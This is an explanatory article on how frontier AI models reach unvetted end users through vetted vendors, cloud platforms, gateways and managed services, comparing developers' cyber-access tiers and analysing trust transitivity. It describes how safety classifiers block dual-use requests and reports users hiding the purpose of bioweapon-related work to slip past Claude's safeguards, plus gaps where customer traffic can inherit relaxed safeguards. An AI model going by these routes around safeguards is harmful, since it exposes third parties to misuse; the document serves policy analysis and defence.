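# Transitive trust when vetted companies resell or build on frontier AI models

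## How a frontier model reaches people its developer never screened

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies train them, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models) and Google (Gemini). The company that trains a model, called its developer, also sets the rules for using it. Most of these rules are the same for everyone, but in a few fields, above all cybersecurity, developers answer certain requests only from companies they have vetted. To vet a company, the developer checks its identity, work and security before granting access.

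Many vetted companies serve customers of their own. For example, a security vendor builds a product on the model and sells it to a hospital, where an analyst uses it. The vendor is an intermediary, a company between the developer and the person whose request the model answers. The hospital is the end user, the person or organisation whose need the model ultimately serves, whether or not they type anything.

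Lawyers who study AI regulation describe much the same chain. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) trace it from the developer through one or more "deployers", who adapt the model, to the user. In their account, nobody in the chain has complete information. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will do with them, while users know what they are doing with the model but may not know how it fails.

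### One request, there and back

Elastic, which sells search and security software, publishes an unusual amount about how frontier models reach its customers. Suppose a hospital analyst uses Elastic Security, the company's product for detecting and investigating attacks, and asks its AI assistant to explain an alert about a strange login.

The hospital has its contract and account with Elastic. It has no API key of its own. An API key is a secret code that software sends with each request so that the model's supplier knows which account to serve and charge. In October 2025, Elastic advertised its service as a way to reduce the friction of contracts, keys and outside services. Elastic also bills the hospital, charging for each million tokens, the words and pieces of words that go into the model and come out.

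Products of this kind typically add their own instructions and data from the alert to the analyst's question, so the model probably receives all of this as its prompt. Elastic's inference service then passes the prompt on. Elastic's *Region and hosting* warns customers that outside providers may process such requests on other clouds or in other regions. Elastic lists Google's and Amazon's terms for Claude models and Microsoft's terms for OpenAI's main GPT models. This implies that Elastic holds the contract, account and key with the cloud company, which bills Elastic. Elastic still makes its customers responsible for reading and accepting the provider's terms before they use a model, so the hospital agrees to the terms of a company with which it has no account and which may never learn the hospital's name.

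If the hospital has picked a Claude model, the cloud company's machines now run it. The only remaining contract at this step is between the cloud company and Anthropic. Neither Elastic nor the hospital needs an Anthropic account or key to send the request. The cloud company collects the money, and Anthropic earns revenue from the exchange. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic has no access to customers' inputs and outputs on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, except for a class of "Covered Models", whose traffic it may keep and review for safety regardless of what it has promised about retention elsewhere.

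The answer returns by the same route, and little record of the exchange remains. Elastic says its log records the time, the model, the region and whether the request succeeded. It lists a retention period of zero days for most models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and the Gemini language models. A zero-day period, known in the industry as zero data retention, means that no company along the route stores prompts or outputs once the model has served the request. If a copy of the hospital's question survives, it is probably in the hospital's own Elastic system.

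The chain can have more links than these, and the hospital's analyst would hardly notice an extra one. A preview of Elastic's documentation from early 2026 describes Elastic routing requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many models. The current documentation does not mention OpenRouter.

### Why developers block some requests by default

Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* lists security work that the company's ordinary models do for anyone without special permission: reviewing code for security, modelling threats, fixing known problems, sorting through alerts, and finding vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) in the user's own source code. Beyond these tasks, the difficulty is that finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the user wants to fix it or use it to break in. Such abilities are usually called dual use.

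Developers deal with this partly through classifiers, separate AI systems that watch the traffic and stop what looks dangerous. For the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four categories:

- Prohibited use covers things like ransomware, malware development and sabotage of power or water systems, where attackers gain far more than defenders do.
- High-risk dual use covers penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission, to find the weak points), writing exploits (code that turns a flaw into a break-in), and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss.
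- Low-risk dual use covers scanning public systems and finding flaws that existing tools already find.
- Benign use covers debugging, patching, reading logs and taking malware apart to see how it works.

Anthropic meant the Fable 5 classifiers to stop everything in the first two categories and a large fraction of the third. It calls the blocking in the third category a safety margin, because stopping many harmless requests lets fewer harmful ones through. This can hinder defenders. Malware reverse engineering is in the benign category, but according to the October 2026 help page, classifiers may still interrupt malware analysis.

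Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as those for evading antivirus software. In the high-risk category, nothing in the task itself distinguishes good uses from bad, so Anthropic distinguishes them by context, including who does the work and under what authorisation.

This line is hard to apply because neither fact is in the prompt. A penetration tester can write that the client has agreed to the test, but an attacker can write the same sentence, and a classifier that reads only text can't tell them apart. With vetting, the developer checks the applicant once, then relaxes the safeguards for that applicant's account, blocking fewer requests than it would for the public.

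OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses two requests to show how responses depend on a user's access level. The models are a few generations old now, but the mechanism is the same. The first request was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 refused and offered a version scanner and detection rules instead. For an approved user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was to run that exploit against a live machine. GPT-5.5 refused even for the approved user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant open to fewer customers, broke into the test machine and reported its system details.

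OpenAI trained the Cyber variant mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to be much more capable. So the ordinary model already had the skill, and approval determined who could use it. OpenAI still blocked approved defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. Anthropic stated in July 2026 that an ordinary application to its programme would not unlock prohibited uses.

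The developer adjusts a setting on an account. In September 2026 Anthropic told an applicant, in the email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that it would no longer block dual-use security work by default for the listed accounts. OpenAI controls permission more finely through its programme, Daybreak. Under the rules of late November 2026, it reduces refusals only where an administrator has enabled access and the individual request has Daybreak switched on. Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and the more permissive Red. OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards under Blue and has relaxed ones only under Red.

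Even so, the setting doesn't depend on who originated the request. A request from the approved company's own engineer and one that the engineer's software passes along for a customer can carry the same key and the same setting. Both developers therefore limit this access to a company's internal work unless they separately approve broader use, for which Anthropic asks for a second application.

### What each intermediary sells

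How much an intermediary could tell the developer about its customers depends on its business. Some intermediaries sell the model largely unchanged and others sell work done with it, so they have different reasons to ask customers questions. Several companies do both.

| Business | What it sells | How it earns | Who writes the prompt | Who sees the raw output | What it has reason to know about customers |
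|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Hosted models, next to computing and storage | A share of the model's price, plus the rest of the cloud bill | The customer | The customer | Who pays; more for large accounts |
| Gateway | Many models through one interface and one bill | A small fee, or subscriptions | The customer or the customer's users | Whoever wrote the prompt | That the payment cleared |
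| Reseller | Access to the model, largely unchanged | A supplier's discount, if it has one, and sales of other services | The customer | The customer | Enough to send a bill |
| Wrapper | A product with its own interface, instructions and tools | Subscriptions and usage charges | The product, often around the customer's words | Depends on the design | The sales contract and how the customer uses the product |
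| Managed service | Finished work | Fees for the work | The intermediary's staff | The staff | Whose systems these are and who has agreed to the work |
| Customer's own key | Software, with the model bought elsewhere | Licences or a routing fee | The customer or the product | The customer or the product | Little about the model account, which is the customer's |

Cloud platforms are the largest of these channels by revenue. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus put sales through Amazon and Google at about $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of revenue. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for those sales, or about 16 cents per dollar. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that cloud marketplaces' share of revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of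 2026.

At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a delay on their side could hurt its cash flow even where it had its own contract with the customer. The two companies also have other leverage over Anthropic. They rent it chips and sell rival AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

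The evidence so far suggests that a developer can depend heavily on a channel without accepting whatever oversight it provides. Anthropic's verification programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Amazon Bedrock does not yet allow that review, so Anthropic has restricted the programme on Bedrock to a narrow group of customers who already hold exemptions from data retention, giving up some reach on one of its largest channels.

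A gateway works on much thinner margins. OpenRouter passes on each provider's price without a markup and takes 5.5% when a customer buys credits, with a minimum of 80 cents. Someone who buys $20 of credits therefore pays OpenRouter $1.10, which has to cover card processing, servers and support before any of it can go toward checking who the customer is. OpenRouter accepts cards, Alipay and USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. A card payment implies that some bank once checked the cardholder, which a USDC payment need not. By default OpenRouter logs timestamps, models and token counts but not prompts, though model providers can report accounts that abuse their services. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation* describes a similar service that adds no fee to the provider's rates.

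A gateway's customer is often a software company with its own users, which puts the end user one step further from the model's developer. Vercel, which runs a gateway for web developers, lets customers attach a code of up to 64 characters to each request so that the model's supplier can tell end users apart. Vercel tells customers to keep personal information out of the code, so a model developer that receives it can single out a user who misbehaves without knowing who that user is.

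Resellers look similar from the customer's side, and how they make money is less obvious. DigitalOcean, a cloud host, bills its own customers for other companies' commercial models, at prices that match each provider's published rates, and charges nothing for the hub through which it sells them. If there is a margin it must lie in a discount from the supplier or in whatever else the customer buys from DigitalOcean. Resale also needs a right to resell, and a logo on a partner page does not establish one. Under Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, joining the company's partner programme gives a firm no right to use Claude, resell it or sublicense it; that depends on a separate customer agreement. (Some sellers do without any agreement at all and pool accounts behind the developer's back.)

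A wrapper is a product that includes the model as one of its parts. Elastic Security is one example. Scanners that inspect add-ons for AI agents and report hidden threats are another, and Cisco is testing OpenAI's cyber models in them, according to the partner list in OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. Safety depends on how much access to the model the product gives its customers. Anthropic calls a product constrained if its customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, and calls any other product that customers use unconstrained. A scanner that returns a list of findings could be constrained. A chat box that passes the customer's words to the model and prints the reply is unconstrained, and its customers can do much of what the vendor can with the model.

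In a managed service, the intermediary's own staff run the model on systems the customer owns or operates, and the customer gets a report or repaired code but no direct access to the model. SentinelOne's experts, for example, use OpenAI's cyber models to analyse malware and evidence of break-ins for clients. OpenAI says partner teams stay "hands-on-keyboard". When it opened its partner programme in June 2026, ITPro reported that customers would benefit from the model while only the partners had direct access. The managed service has the best reason of all these businesses to know its customer. A firm that tests a hospital's network needs to know that the hospital owns the network and has agreed to the test, if only because the work may otherwise be a crime.

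In the last arrangement, a customer who already has an account with a developer or a cloud company uses the API key from that account in another company's software. Elastic supports this alongside its built-in models, and OpenRouter charges for it only above $25,000 of usage a month. The customer holds the contract, account and key and pays the bill, while the software company supplies only the tool. The developer or its cloud partner therefore has at least a direct relationship with the party using the model.

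Anthropic can also vet some users who get its model through an intermediary. On coding platforms that support its verification programme, a user can request an enrolment link and apply directly to Anthropic. The approval is attached to the user's profile on that platform. This works only if the platform cooperates and the user applies, but it shows that there is no technical reason the end user must stay unknown to the developer.

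### The customer's customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who a customer is and what business they do, partly so that it can later notice transactions that do not fit. Vetting by an AI developer is a form of KYC. The developer learns who the applicant is and what security work it does, and can then compare the applicant's traffic with that description.

KYC in this simple form stops at the first customer. NopSec, a security vendor whose platform runs on Claude through Amazon Bedrock, announced that its place in Anthropic's programme meant the platform could bypass the default blocks on legitimate dual-use work. The announcement came before Anthropic wrote its October 2026 rules, under which Anthropic is not yet taking applications for products. Cycode, which sells tools for securing software development, also announced verified access to Claude's dual-use capabilities.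 Anthropic had vetted both vendors, but their business is serving other companies.

OpenAI has gone further by letting approved partners put its cyber models into products, managed services and work for individual clients, according to an August 2026 release that Pipeline reposted. In September, Elastic announced that it would bring those models into Elastic Security through its inference service, the same one that carried the hospital's question about a strange login. The hospital could then use models that OpenAI withholds from the general public, again without separate infrastructure. OpenAI can find out a good deal about Elastic before agreeing to this, but it may know much less about the hospital, or about the next customer, who may only claim to be a hospital.

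## What vetting a company establishes

A developer vetting a company can check who the company is, what it wants the model for, whether its people are competent, how well it protects its accounts, and how it has behaved in the past. The developer then gives a single yes or no, even though some of the evidence is much weaker than the rest and some goes out of date within days.

### The evidence and how long it lasts

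Identity is the easiest of the five to check. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside firm, Persona, runs "Know Your Business" verification, the corporate version of "Know Your Customer" (KYC) checks. A company's legal identity rarely changes, but its link to the person using the account is less reliable, because staff leave, thieves steal passwords and some people rent out verified accounts.

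The developer relies mostly on the applicant's own description of their purpose. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* adds a plausibility test by requiring the research to fit the applicant's institutional mission. An applicant can still depart from the stated purpose after approval. In its September 2026 approval email, Anthropic limited the grant to the uses the applicant had described and reserved the right to narrow or revoke it if the activity went beyond them.

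Evidence of competence includes professional certificates, published research and public credit for finding flaws. People lose skills slowly, but a firm can lose its certified testers the month after approval. A very good penetration tester can also be a criminal, so checking competence mainly screens out people with no professional need for dangerous help.

A company's security controls can change quickly. Developers can enforce some of them in software, for example by accepting only API keys that expire within seven days. For others, they rely on the company's own statements. Under OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, an organisation can declare that its staff log in securely instead of enrolling each account in OpenAI's own scheme. Applicants for higher access at Anthropic declare, among other things, that they run background checks. So even with its direct customers, the developer depends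 on checks that someone else has made.

Past conduct is the hardest to document. Google says it checks conduct directly, through background checks on the security history and "record of ethical operations" of applicants to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, a restricted programme for cyber defenders. Anthropic's published requirements cover conduct only indirectly, through evidence such as a client reference from the last 12 months. A new company has little conduct to check, and an older company's record may become less relevant if its owners change.

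*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists access that outlasts its purpose among seven security risks, and time-bound access among the principles behind its proposed controls. The paper is about outside evaluators who test models, but vetted companies raise the same problem. Anthropic asks for a current security certificate when a company applies, but its published rules give no date on which the approval expires. Anthropic can review an approval at any time, but it would need something to prompt the review. OpenAI requires its biology customers to report any material change to what they wrote on the form, but relies on them to do so.

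### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026. All three tiers include the same models but differ in which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. The models include Claude Mythos, which Anthropic withholds from the general public. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the public Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
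|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, imitating real attackers | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
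| Login and security | Multi-factor login; from 15 December 2026, a phishing-resistant kind | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| API keys in Anthropic's console | Must expire within seven days; banned from 15 December 2026 | Switched off | Switched off |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

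Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The phishing-resistant kind, such as a hardware key, doesn't work on a fake login page. Anthropic recommends replacing API keys, which work for anyone who copies them, with a system that gives software short-lived credentials.

A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one of four proofs in its own name:

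- a listing as an organisation that assigns CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams
- a testing accreditation such as CREST
- a recent CVE credit, meaning public acknowledgement for reporting a flaw

The CVE credit is probably the easiest for a small firm to get. A firm with none of the four must have been in the business register for at least a year, publish information about its testing services and have at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also document a job from the past year with a redacted statement of work or test report, or with a client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

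These are reasonable tests of whether a firm is real and knows its trade. They are weaker on authorisation. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic's list for testing firms has no such item, although testing firms are the ones that usually attack other people's systems. (Client work still needs its separate approval.)

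For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth "in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or interbank transfer networks, and list what they can't do with Red Team Access. Operating critical infrastructure isn't enough by itself. Anthropic's published rules don't explain what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant.

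Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing now move to Specialized Access without having to seek approval again for current models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early Mythos model to the project's 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

### OpenAI, Google and the biology programmes

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, also called Trusted Access for Cyber, has had Blue and Red tiers since August 2026. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI tested how much each tier unlocked at the time by measuring how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing authentication or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed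 95.0%.

Blue helps with everyday defensive work, where OpenAI's filters had been blocking legitimate requests. But it made almost no difference on the most dangerous requests in this test, so the checks for Red matter most.

A company fills in an application form, then goes through Persona's verification and OpenAI's review of whether it is eligible and suitable. Access to Red requires separate approval, and access to GPT-6 Cyber, a more recent specialised model, requires a further approval. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, which puts all staff logins under the company's central control. By default, customers can reach GPT-6 Cyber through the API only from network addresses they have registered in advance.

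OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about what evidence it accepts from applicants, and its help pages have no equivalent of Anthropic's list of accreditations and CVE credits. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and a commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval. A hospital that hears its vendor has Daybreak Red can conclude that OpenAI approved the vendor, but can't tell what evidence OpenAI relied on.

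Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. The identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Google launched Fairwind on 2 September 2026 for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, must track how employees use it, and may not share or resell it. When Google first restricted a cyber model that July, it had published no selection criteria (TechRepublic, 2026, *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*). The Fairwind page mentions criteria but still does not list them, and it refers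 applicants to a Google Cloud account team.

In biology, developers pay more attention to the institution around the user. OpenAI's biology customers must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against rogue insiders and a named person who oversees access. They must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. Under its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers only select institutions for a less restricted version of its services and looks at their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic worked with the US government to enroll the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos 5.1.

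### Why a real name doesn't reveal intent

Anthropic has already encountered users who probably had genuine credentials but were not open about their purpose. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers tried to hide the purpose of their work so that Claude's safeguards would not stop them.

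These people would probably have passed both an identity check and a competence check. Tom's Guide points out that in biology a single request can look legitimate even when it contributes to a dangerous project. Like a security vendor, the platform also stood between the developer and many users with different aims, so Anthropic would have learned little about any one user by vetting the platform.

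OpenAI concedes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with other safeguards. Anthropic bans "any request with stated malicious intent" in all three tiers, but a competent attacker wouldn't reveal that intent.

Identity checks still do some good. A company that has given its real name can lose its access and its reputation, and a developer that finds misuse knows whom to contact. This risk deters a company with something to lose much more than someone who expects to use the account once and abandon it.

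### What a grant attaches to

Neither developer gives permission to a company as a whole. Anthropic ties a grant to one account, identified by its organisation ID, and the grant doesn't cover the company's other accounts. On the API, an administrator assigns the grant to a workspace, a subdivision of the account with its own members and traffic. The looser safeguards apply only in that workspace, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. On Enterprise plans, the administrator assigns the grant to a role instead, such as "malware analyst".

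A vendor might use the same account for its researchers, who study malware with the model, and for a chat assistant used by its 500 customers. If the grant covered the whole account, all 500 customers would get the looser safeguards, even though no one had decided to give them that access.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* required a customer to reserve an entire organisation or workspace for internal security work. Now an administrator can switch Daybreak on for a single internal project and keep customer traffic in another. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic allows this kind of access in the default project or workspace, where many companies' existing traffic probably runs. Anthropic's Team plan has no such divisions, so a grant covers every user on the account. Anthropic forbids Team customers to serve their own customers from that account without further approval.

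But scoping depends on the vendor sorting its traffic correctly. If a vendor sends customer requests through its internal workspace, by accident or to save trouble, those requests get the looser safeguards too.

Seat limits don't solve this either. The 75 seats in Red Team Access cover everyone who belongs to the approved workspaces, plus every administrator of the organisation. If the company exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose that access until it is back under. This restrains a company that hands out logins too freely, but it doesn't stop one approved employee's software from forwarding requests from thousands of customers.

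### Whom the work is for

Almost nothing in the ordinary application describes the applicant's customers. The registration number, certificates, CVE credits and login rules are all about the applicant. The closest it comes is the statement of work or client reference that Anthropic asks small testing firms to provide. This shows that the firm has had a client, but the firm may black out the client's details, and its next client could be someone else. Anthropic asks who uses a product only when a company applies separately to serve customers with it.

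There are two partial exceptions. In October 2026, Anthropic listed "who the work is ultimately for" among the reasons it might turn an organisation down. It saw a higher risk that capabilities would be passed on or repurposed if an organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considered whether someone could divert the access or compel the organisation to hand it over. Anthropic had removed the list from the help page by December, though its reviewers may still consider these factors. OpenAI asks applicants on its form whether they are a government entity or directly support a government's work.

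Both exceptions deal with a type of customer. A vendor could truthfully answer that it sells mainly to private companies, and the developer would still not know which companies or whether the vendor had checked them.

### Defenders who can't get in

The most common complaint about vetting is that it keeps out people who need the models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get an early Mythos model, and that AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Small firms have good reason to worry, since a testing firm in its first year can't get Red Team Access through Anthropic's route for smaller firms. Independent researchers who develop exploits can't apply for the tier that covers this work at either Anthropic or OpenAI, however good their record.

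Foreign defenders can pass every check and still lose access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that on 2 June 2026 Anthropic was extending Mythos to 150 more organisations in 15 countries. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that ten days later the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, covering every foreign country and foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off all its customers.

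Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, recounts that the government then let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile and notes that such models can help defenders worldwide. Even so, Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to give more organisations access, including foreign ones.

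The developers have several replies. Individuals can get access to the lower tiers, and Anthropic's Defense Access is open to bug bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software. The public models have also become more useful. Anyone can now use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund of model credits for open-source projects.

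The most ambitious reply is to reach defenders through companies that are already approved. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model, and that someone who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less harm. Anthropic therefore wants to put Mythos inside the security products that hospitals and utilities already use. OpenAI's partner programme has the same aim, and Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the partners that will use OpenAI's cyber models to protect their customers.

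Access through a vetted partner works well for a hospital that just wants its systems patched, perhaps better than direct access, since the hospital may have nobody who could use the raw model well. It works less well for a small security firm, which would have to buy from a larger competitor that got access first. It also leaves the partners with much of the work of finding out who the customers are.

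## Does trust in a company extend to its customers?

A developer that lets an approved vendor choose its own customers needs some version of this argument:

1. The developer has good reason to trust the vendor with a capability, such as writing exploits.
2. The vendor has good reason to trust its customers.
3. So the developer has good reason to trust those customers with that capability.

An AI company can be right to trust a vendor, and the vendor right to trust a customer, without the AI company being right to trust that customer. Suppose a vendor has passed every check for Anthropic's Red Team Access and has sold a scanner to the same logistics firm for six years. The firm pays on time and honors its contract, so the vendor has good reason to trust it. But none of this is evidence about whether someone at the firm would use a tool that writes exploits to attack a competitor.

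### What the argument needs

The first gap is that the two premises may be about different capabilities. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang gives the example of Alice, who trusts Bob with her child, and Bob, who trusts Eric to fix his car. It doesn't follow that Alice should trust Eric with her child, or even with her car. Jøsang requires the last link in a chain of trust to cover the same purpose as every earlier link, or a narrower one. The vendor trusts the logistics firm to pay and to use a scanner properly, which is different from trusting it with exploits.

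The standard of checking can also differ, because higher stakes call for stronger reasons to trust. Jøsang separates reliability trust, an estimate of how likely someone is to do as expected, from decision trust, a willingness to depend on them in a given situation. A person might refuse to climb down an old rope in a fire drill but use it in a real fire, because the rope is just as strong but the alternative is worse. A vendor and a developer could agree on how likely a customer is to misbehave and still disagree about whether to serve it. The vendor may be considering the risk of an unpaid invoice, while the developer has to consider the risk that the customer will attack other people's systems.

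The largest gap is in what the developer trusts the vendor to do. Jøsang distinguishes functional trust, which is trust in someone to do a job, from referral trust, which is trust in someone to recommend others for it. In a valid chain, the last link is functional trust and every earlier link is referral trust. *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity* (Jøsang and Pope, 2005) develops such requirements for whole networks of trust. Developers' vetting mostly supports functional trust. Security certificates and CVE credits show that a vendor's staff can find flaws and handle them responsibly, but not that its sales team would recognise a front company.

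Even an honest and competent recommendation can mislead. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, imagines that Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always given him excellent service. But Carol did so because she fancies him, so Alice gets a worse deal. Similarly, a customer may treat its vendor well because it wants something from the vendor, and have no such reason to treat anyone else well.

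With these gaps filled, the argument becomes:

1. The developer has good reason to trust the vendor to judge who can safely have a particular capability, by a standard the developer accepts.
2. The vendor has judged a particular customer for that capability, by that standard, and has told the developer the result.
3. So the developer has good reason to trust that customer with that capability.

This version is much stronger but requires more evidence. The developer would have to examine how the vendor checks its customers, and the vendor would have to check them for something it may never have considered.

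### Trust without consent

Security researchers have a practical reason to reject the argument that trust in a company extends to its customers. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) object to any account of trust that lets B add to A's trust assumptions without A's consent or even knowledge. On such an account, a developer that approved one vendor would also trust all of the vendor's customers, including those who joined after the approval.

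In his later paper, Christianson takes an apparent proof that trust is transitive and shows where it fails. In the proof, Alice trusts Bob about a claim if she would believe it when he told her. Suppose she trusts Bob, knows that Bob trusts Carol, and hears Carol make a claim. Alice reasons that Bob would believe Carol if he heard the claim. Since she considers Bob competent, she should believe what he would believe, so she believes Carol.

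The proof must contain a mistake, because it never uses Bob's honesty. It wrongly assumes that Carol's words would mean the same to Bob as they do to Alice. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds the backup copy of Bob's secret key and asks Alice to pass on a message stating the key. Bob knows that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice now believes something false, although Bob has told her nothing.

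Vendors and their customers also have private understandings of what terms mean. Under their contract, "authorised test" might mean that the vendor has seen written permission from the owner of the systems, or that the customer ticked a box. A developer that receives only the phrase can't tell which.

Dependence does pass along the chain. If Alice depends on Bob to do a job and Bob depends on Carol to do it, then Alice depends on Carol, even if she has never heard of her. A developer is in Alice's position as soon as the vendor's first customer starts using the model. The developer bears some of the risk of what that customer does, but still has evidence only about the vendor.

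### How much trust survives each step

When the stronger argument does hold, the developer's trust in the customer should still be weaker than the vendor's. Jøsang's subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs, puts numbers on the loss. An opinion has three parts, belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Let the developer's opinion of the vendor as a judge of customers be (b₁, d₁, u₁), and the vendor's opinion of a customer be (b₂, d₂, u₂). The standard "discounting" rule, which *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still lists, gives the developer's opinion of the customer:

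- belief = b₁ × b₂
- disbelief = b₁ × d₂
- uncertainty = d₁ + u₁ + b₁ × u₂

Suppose, for illustration, that the developer's opinion of the vendor is 0.8 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.15 uncertainty, and the vendor's opinion of a hospital is 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08. The developer's belief in the hospital is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, its disbelief is 0.016 and its uncertainty is 0.264. If the vendor instead sells through a reseller, which it rates 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15, and the reseller rates the hospital 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08, the developer's belief in the hospital falls to about 0.58 and its uncertainty rises to 0.41.

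The lost belief becomes uncertainty rather than disbelief. This seems right, since praise from an unreliable vendor leaves the developer unsure about a hospital but isn't evidence that the hospital is dangerous.

The exact figures deserve less confidence because they depend on the rule used. Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015), in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, use a different rule, which counts part of the uncertainty about a source in the source's favour. In their worked example, the listener's belief in the source is 0.20, and the source's belief in the claim is 0.45. Their rule gives the listener a belief of 0.225 in the claim, while the standard rule would give 0.09. They concede that no benchmark exists for choosing between such models. A developer could reasonably use the formula to see how quickly trust falls along a chain, but not to set a cut-off for approving customers.

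Longer chains also create a risk of counting the same evidence twice. If a distributor looks up a hospital in a public registry and tells the vendor the result, and both then vouch for the hospital, the developer receives two recommendations based on one check. Jøsang proposes that each party pass on the original recommendation unaltered instead of blending it into its own opinion.

### The confused deputy

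A vendor can judge its customers well and still give them power they shouldn't have. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use, so Tymshare let it write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

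The user had no right to change the billing file. The compiler, which in Hardy's words "serves two masters", could not separate its own authority from the user's, so it used its permission for a purpose other than the intended one.

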